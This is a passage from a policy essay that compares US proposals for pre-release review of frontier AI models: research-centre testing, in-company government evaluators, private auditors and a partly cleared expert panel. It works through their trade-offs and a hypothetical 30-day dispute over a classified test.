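The full plan, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, has five steps. Agencies write the classified benchmark. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon orders an evaluation from one of the centres. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs. In a classified report to its sponsor, it then rates the model against each standard as "exceeds threshold," "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold." The NSA director uses the report to make the final decision. Liu borrowed this separation of testing from decision-making from FedRAMP, where independent assessors inspect cloud services and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

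Liu roughly estimates that the work would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon to assign to its research centres. Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which would take about half of that time, or roughly one staff-year per model. A centre would therefore need about 12 people working full-time to evaluate one in 30 days.

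The centres already have secure rooms and cleared staff, and developers do not pay them. Liu also considered CAISI, the civilian testing office, but thought it had too little money and too few people to test so many models so quickly.

The centres are independent of developers but not of the government. All four have sponsors among the agencies that carry out the executive order, and a centre that embarrasses its sponsor risks losing work. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" and argues only that they would be better than an agency checking its own work, which seems right.

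### Government evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called a similar idea one of the most promising suggestions and wanted Congress to require it of every company.

The draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would make these evaluators government staff. They would test models before a company deployed them, even internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

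Evaluators working on site could notice a dangerous ability as it emerged instead of weeks before release. If they also held clearances, they could compare the company's records with classified intelligence. Hashim and colleagues mention no clearance rule for evaluators in any of the bills, but adding one would exclude foreign researchers.

The evaluators would still work for political appointees. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If evaluators inside companies were asked to do the same, their findings could reach political staff before anyone else.

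Two other bills rely on "independent verification organisations" instead of government testers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, which is less prescriptive, grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Under that draft, the verification organisations would have audited whether large developers met the bill's transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks or face penalties (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). An auditor checking whether a company followed its plan may not assess whether the plan was adequate.

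Anthropic has shown lawmakers a rival draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

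| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would review | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Outline on 19 November; discussion draft on 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary could block; emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Government approval required |
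| FRONTIER Act | Original introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925; Trahan has since revised it | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, which Anthropic confirmed in October | Registered evaluators | Government could block only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

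The dates for SAFE and MONITOR come from congressional news releases carried by Targeted News Service. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as the sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, but he has not formally joined Trahan's revision. SAFE is therefore the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. None is law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

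### Private auditors with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors far more access than most outside evaluators have now. Auditors would examine how a model works internally, how the company trained it and how the company uses its computing power. They would also read governance records and interview staff. The audits would cover whole companies because a model can do harm even if nobody outside the developer uses it.

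Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit overseer with government-approved standards could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors have a professional interest in more of this work because they work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models. The safeguards would restrict organisations like theirs, so this interest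 does not weaken the case for them.

Brundage and colleagues argue that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on the government's expertise and capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND's Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They judged that government-enforced standards would achieve the most security but burden companies most, while voluntary certification might need weaker rules to attract members. They were studying how to protect AI systems from theft and misuse, so their findings apply only loosely to judging what a model can do.

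A simpler version of private auditing is about to start. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### A panel with an uncleared majority

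Another possibility is a 15-member panel with only five members needing clearances. Nobody appears to have worked this out in detail for AI. The nearest precedent is the 1990s cryptography committee, but 13 of its 16 members had clearances. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for company secrets, in which only part of an audit team sees the most sensitive material.

The uncleared majority could include foreign researchers, social scientists and people who refuse to accept lifelong limits on what they write. They would decide which questions to ask and vote on the final advice. The cleared members would answer only the questions that needed classified information, and would have to persuade ten colleagues who could not see that information.

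But those ten could not check what the cleared members told them. If the answer depended almost entirely on the secret file, the full panel's vote would add little.

### Arguments about secrecy, speed and power

Supporters of cleared review can fairly argue that some threats are impossible to judge without classified information, but this justifies clearing only the panel members who need it. Officials can also turn classified information into guidance that uncleared people can use, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear questions.

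Confidentiality can also make people more candid. An engineer may describe a failed safeguard to a reviewer in private but not if competitors and lawyers will read the transcript. The National Academies therefore keep drafts private and publish the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. These approaches work less well when the conclusion itself is dangerous, because if a panel announced that a certain model could shut down power plants, thieves would know which model to steal.

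Critics of secret approval answer that the public has little reason to trust a decision it knows nothing about. De Mooy would keep technical findings classified but publish how long the reviews took and what officials decided. A company that lost a dispute would get a written explanation and could appeal to another part of government. Liu's plan does less for the public. Liu writes that people should not have to accept AI's effects "entirely on the basis of institutional faith," but the research centre's report would be classified, so the public would have to trust two institutions instead of one.

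Speed is a serious problem for a panel that follows JASON's summer schedule. The panel could check the government's benchmark each summer and keep a few members on call for disputes. Members who already knew the subject might then give a first answer within two weeks, as the cryptographers did on Anthropic's lattice results.

The 30-day limit is also less firm than it sounds. De Mooy notes that it is unclear when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out. De Mooy wants the company to be free to release the model at the end unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let a model through if the panel was slow, and an official who expected an unwelcome answer could wait for the deadline to pass.

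The last objection is that officials can ignore a panel that only gives advice. Giving the experts power to block a release would solve that, but companies with billions of dollars at stake would then put much more pressure on the experts, and the public could not vote them out. It seems better to let an official decide but require the official to reply to the panel in writing before the model is released. Congress could receive a copy. The official could still reject good advice, but would have to give a reason that others could later check.

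### One disputed test and 30 days

Suppose a company gives the government a new model under the voluntary framework. On day 5, agency staff report that the model took over a simulated power company's network in 6 of 20 classified test runs. Officials describe enough of the test for the company to object that the model started with a working password, which a real attacker would not have. The company then runs its own 20 trials without the password, and the model fails every time. The government wants an answer by day 30.

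Neither result settles the dispute. With 95% confidence, 6 successes in 20 runs could mean a true success rate from about 12% to 54%. No successes in 20 could still mean a rate as high as 17%, and an attacker can try many times. The password probably matters, since chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, so the reviewers need to know how often attackers obtain one. Intelligence agencies may know this. The reviewers also need the company's help to find out whether its safeguards would stop an attacker from using the model.

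Outside the summer, a JASON-style panel could perhaps bring in three or four suitable members at short notice. They could see the test and the intelligence if officials agreed they had a need to know, but would need the company's permission to see its records. They would advise the NSA director, who would decide, and the agency could keep their report secret. The panel would have been more useful the previous summer, when a member reviewing the benchmark might have questioned the password.

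At a research centre, about a dozen staff would have both the model and the classified test. They could run hundreds of trials with and without the password and probably measure both success rates well by day 20. Liu limits the centres to technical findings, so the staff could say less about real attackers and might have to answer "undetermined." The NSA director would still have to decide. The report would be classified, and Liu's five steps include no appeal for the company.

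Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might have found the ability months earlier, when the company first wanted to use the model internally. They would know its safeguards well and, if cleared, could also read the intelligence. The commerce secretary would decide and could block the release. The sponsors promise due process, which should give the company some way to challenge the test. How much the public learned would depend on the final law and the secretary.

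Private auditors could establish whether the company's 20 trials were fair and whether its safeguards worked, but without clearances they could not judge the government's test. Under the current voluntary arrangement, the company would decide whether to release the model, unless officials used some other power to stop it. The public might eventually get a redacted report. Under Anthropic's draft bill, auditors who found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

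One option is a mostly uncleared panel of 15, with five cleared members. All 15 would see the company's records under a private agreement and list the facts the answer depended on. The cleared members would examine the test and the intelligence, then tell the others as much as classification officers allowed. The full panel would vote by about day 25, and an official would decide and reply in writing. On day 30 the panel would publish its advice, the vote and how much of the case depended on secret evidence.

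The next table shows how each design would cope if the review went wrong in one of the ways that earlier panels experienced.

| Design | Officials try to remove the experts | Someone suppresses the report | The question is too narrow | Expertise is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON-style panel | Members keep their university jobs, but one cancelled contract could end the work | Poor: the sponsor owns the report | Members can argue about the question or decline it | Poor: every member needs a clearance |
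| Research centre | The sponsor can send the work to another centre | Poor: the report goes only to officials | Poor: staff test against fixed thresholds | Strong on hacking, but limited to cleared staff |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators | Poor: officials can reassign them | The company cannot bury the findings, but officials might | Daily access helps them follow up surprises | Depends on government pay and any clearance rule |
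| Private auditors | Officials cannot dismiss them, but the company may replace them | The company may redact the report, though a regulator might see it all | Good if auditors set the scope, poor if they check only compliance | Wide choice of experts, but no classified facts |
| Mostly uncleared panel | Officials could revoke five clearances, but ten members could say so publicly | Uncleared members could publish a dissent, if their agreements allowed it | Good: the majority writes the questions | Good overall, though five cleared members cannot cover every field |

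The mostly uncleared panel does best in the table, but it is the least tested, and some of its advantages depend on unwritten contracts. An agency that paid for the panel might classify its whole report, as the Department of Homeland Security did with a study of the electric grid that used public sources. Foreign members could also lose access to the model if the Commerce Department repeated its June order against Anthropic.

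Suppression is the hardest failure to prevent, because each design gives an agency or a company some control over what the public can read. To reduce the danger, the parties could agree on day 1, before anyone knows the result, to publish a few specific facts on day 30. These could include the decision, whether the experts agreed with it and whether the withheld evidence was central to their view. In the power-company example, none of these facts would reveal the password, the test or how the model got in.
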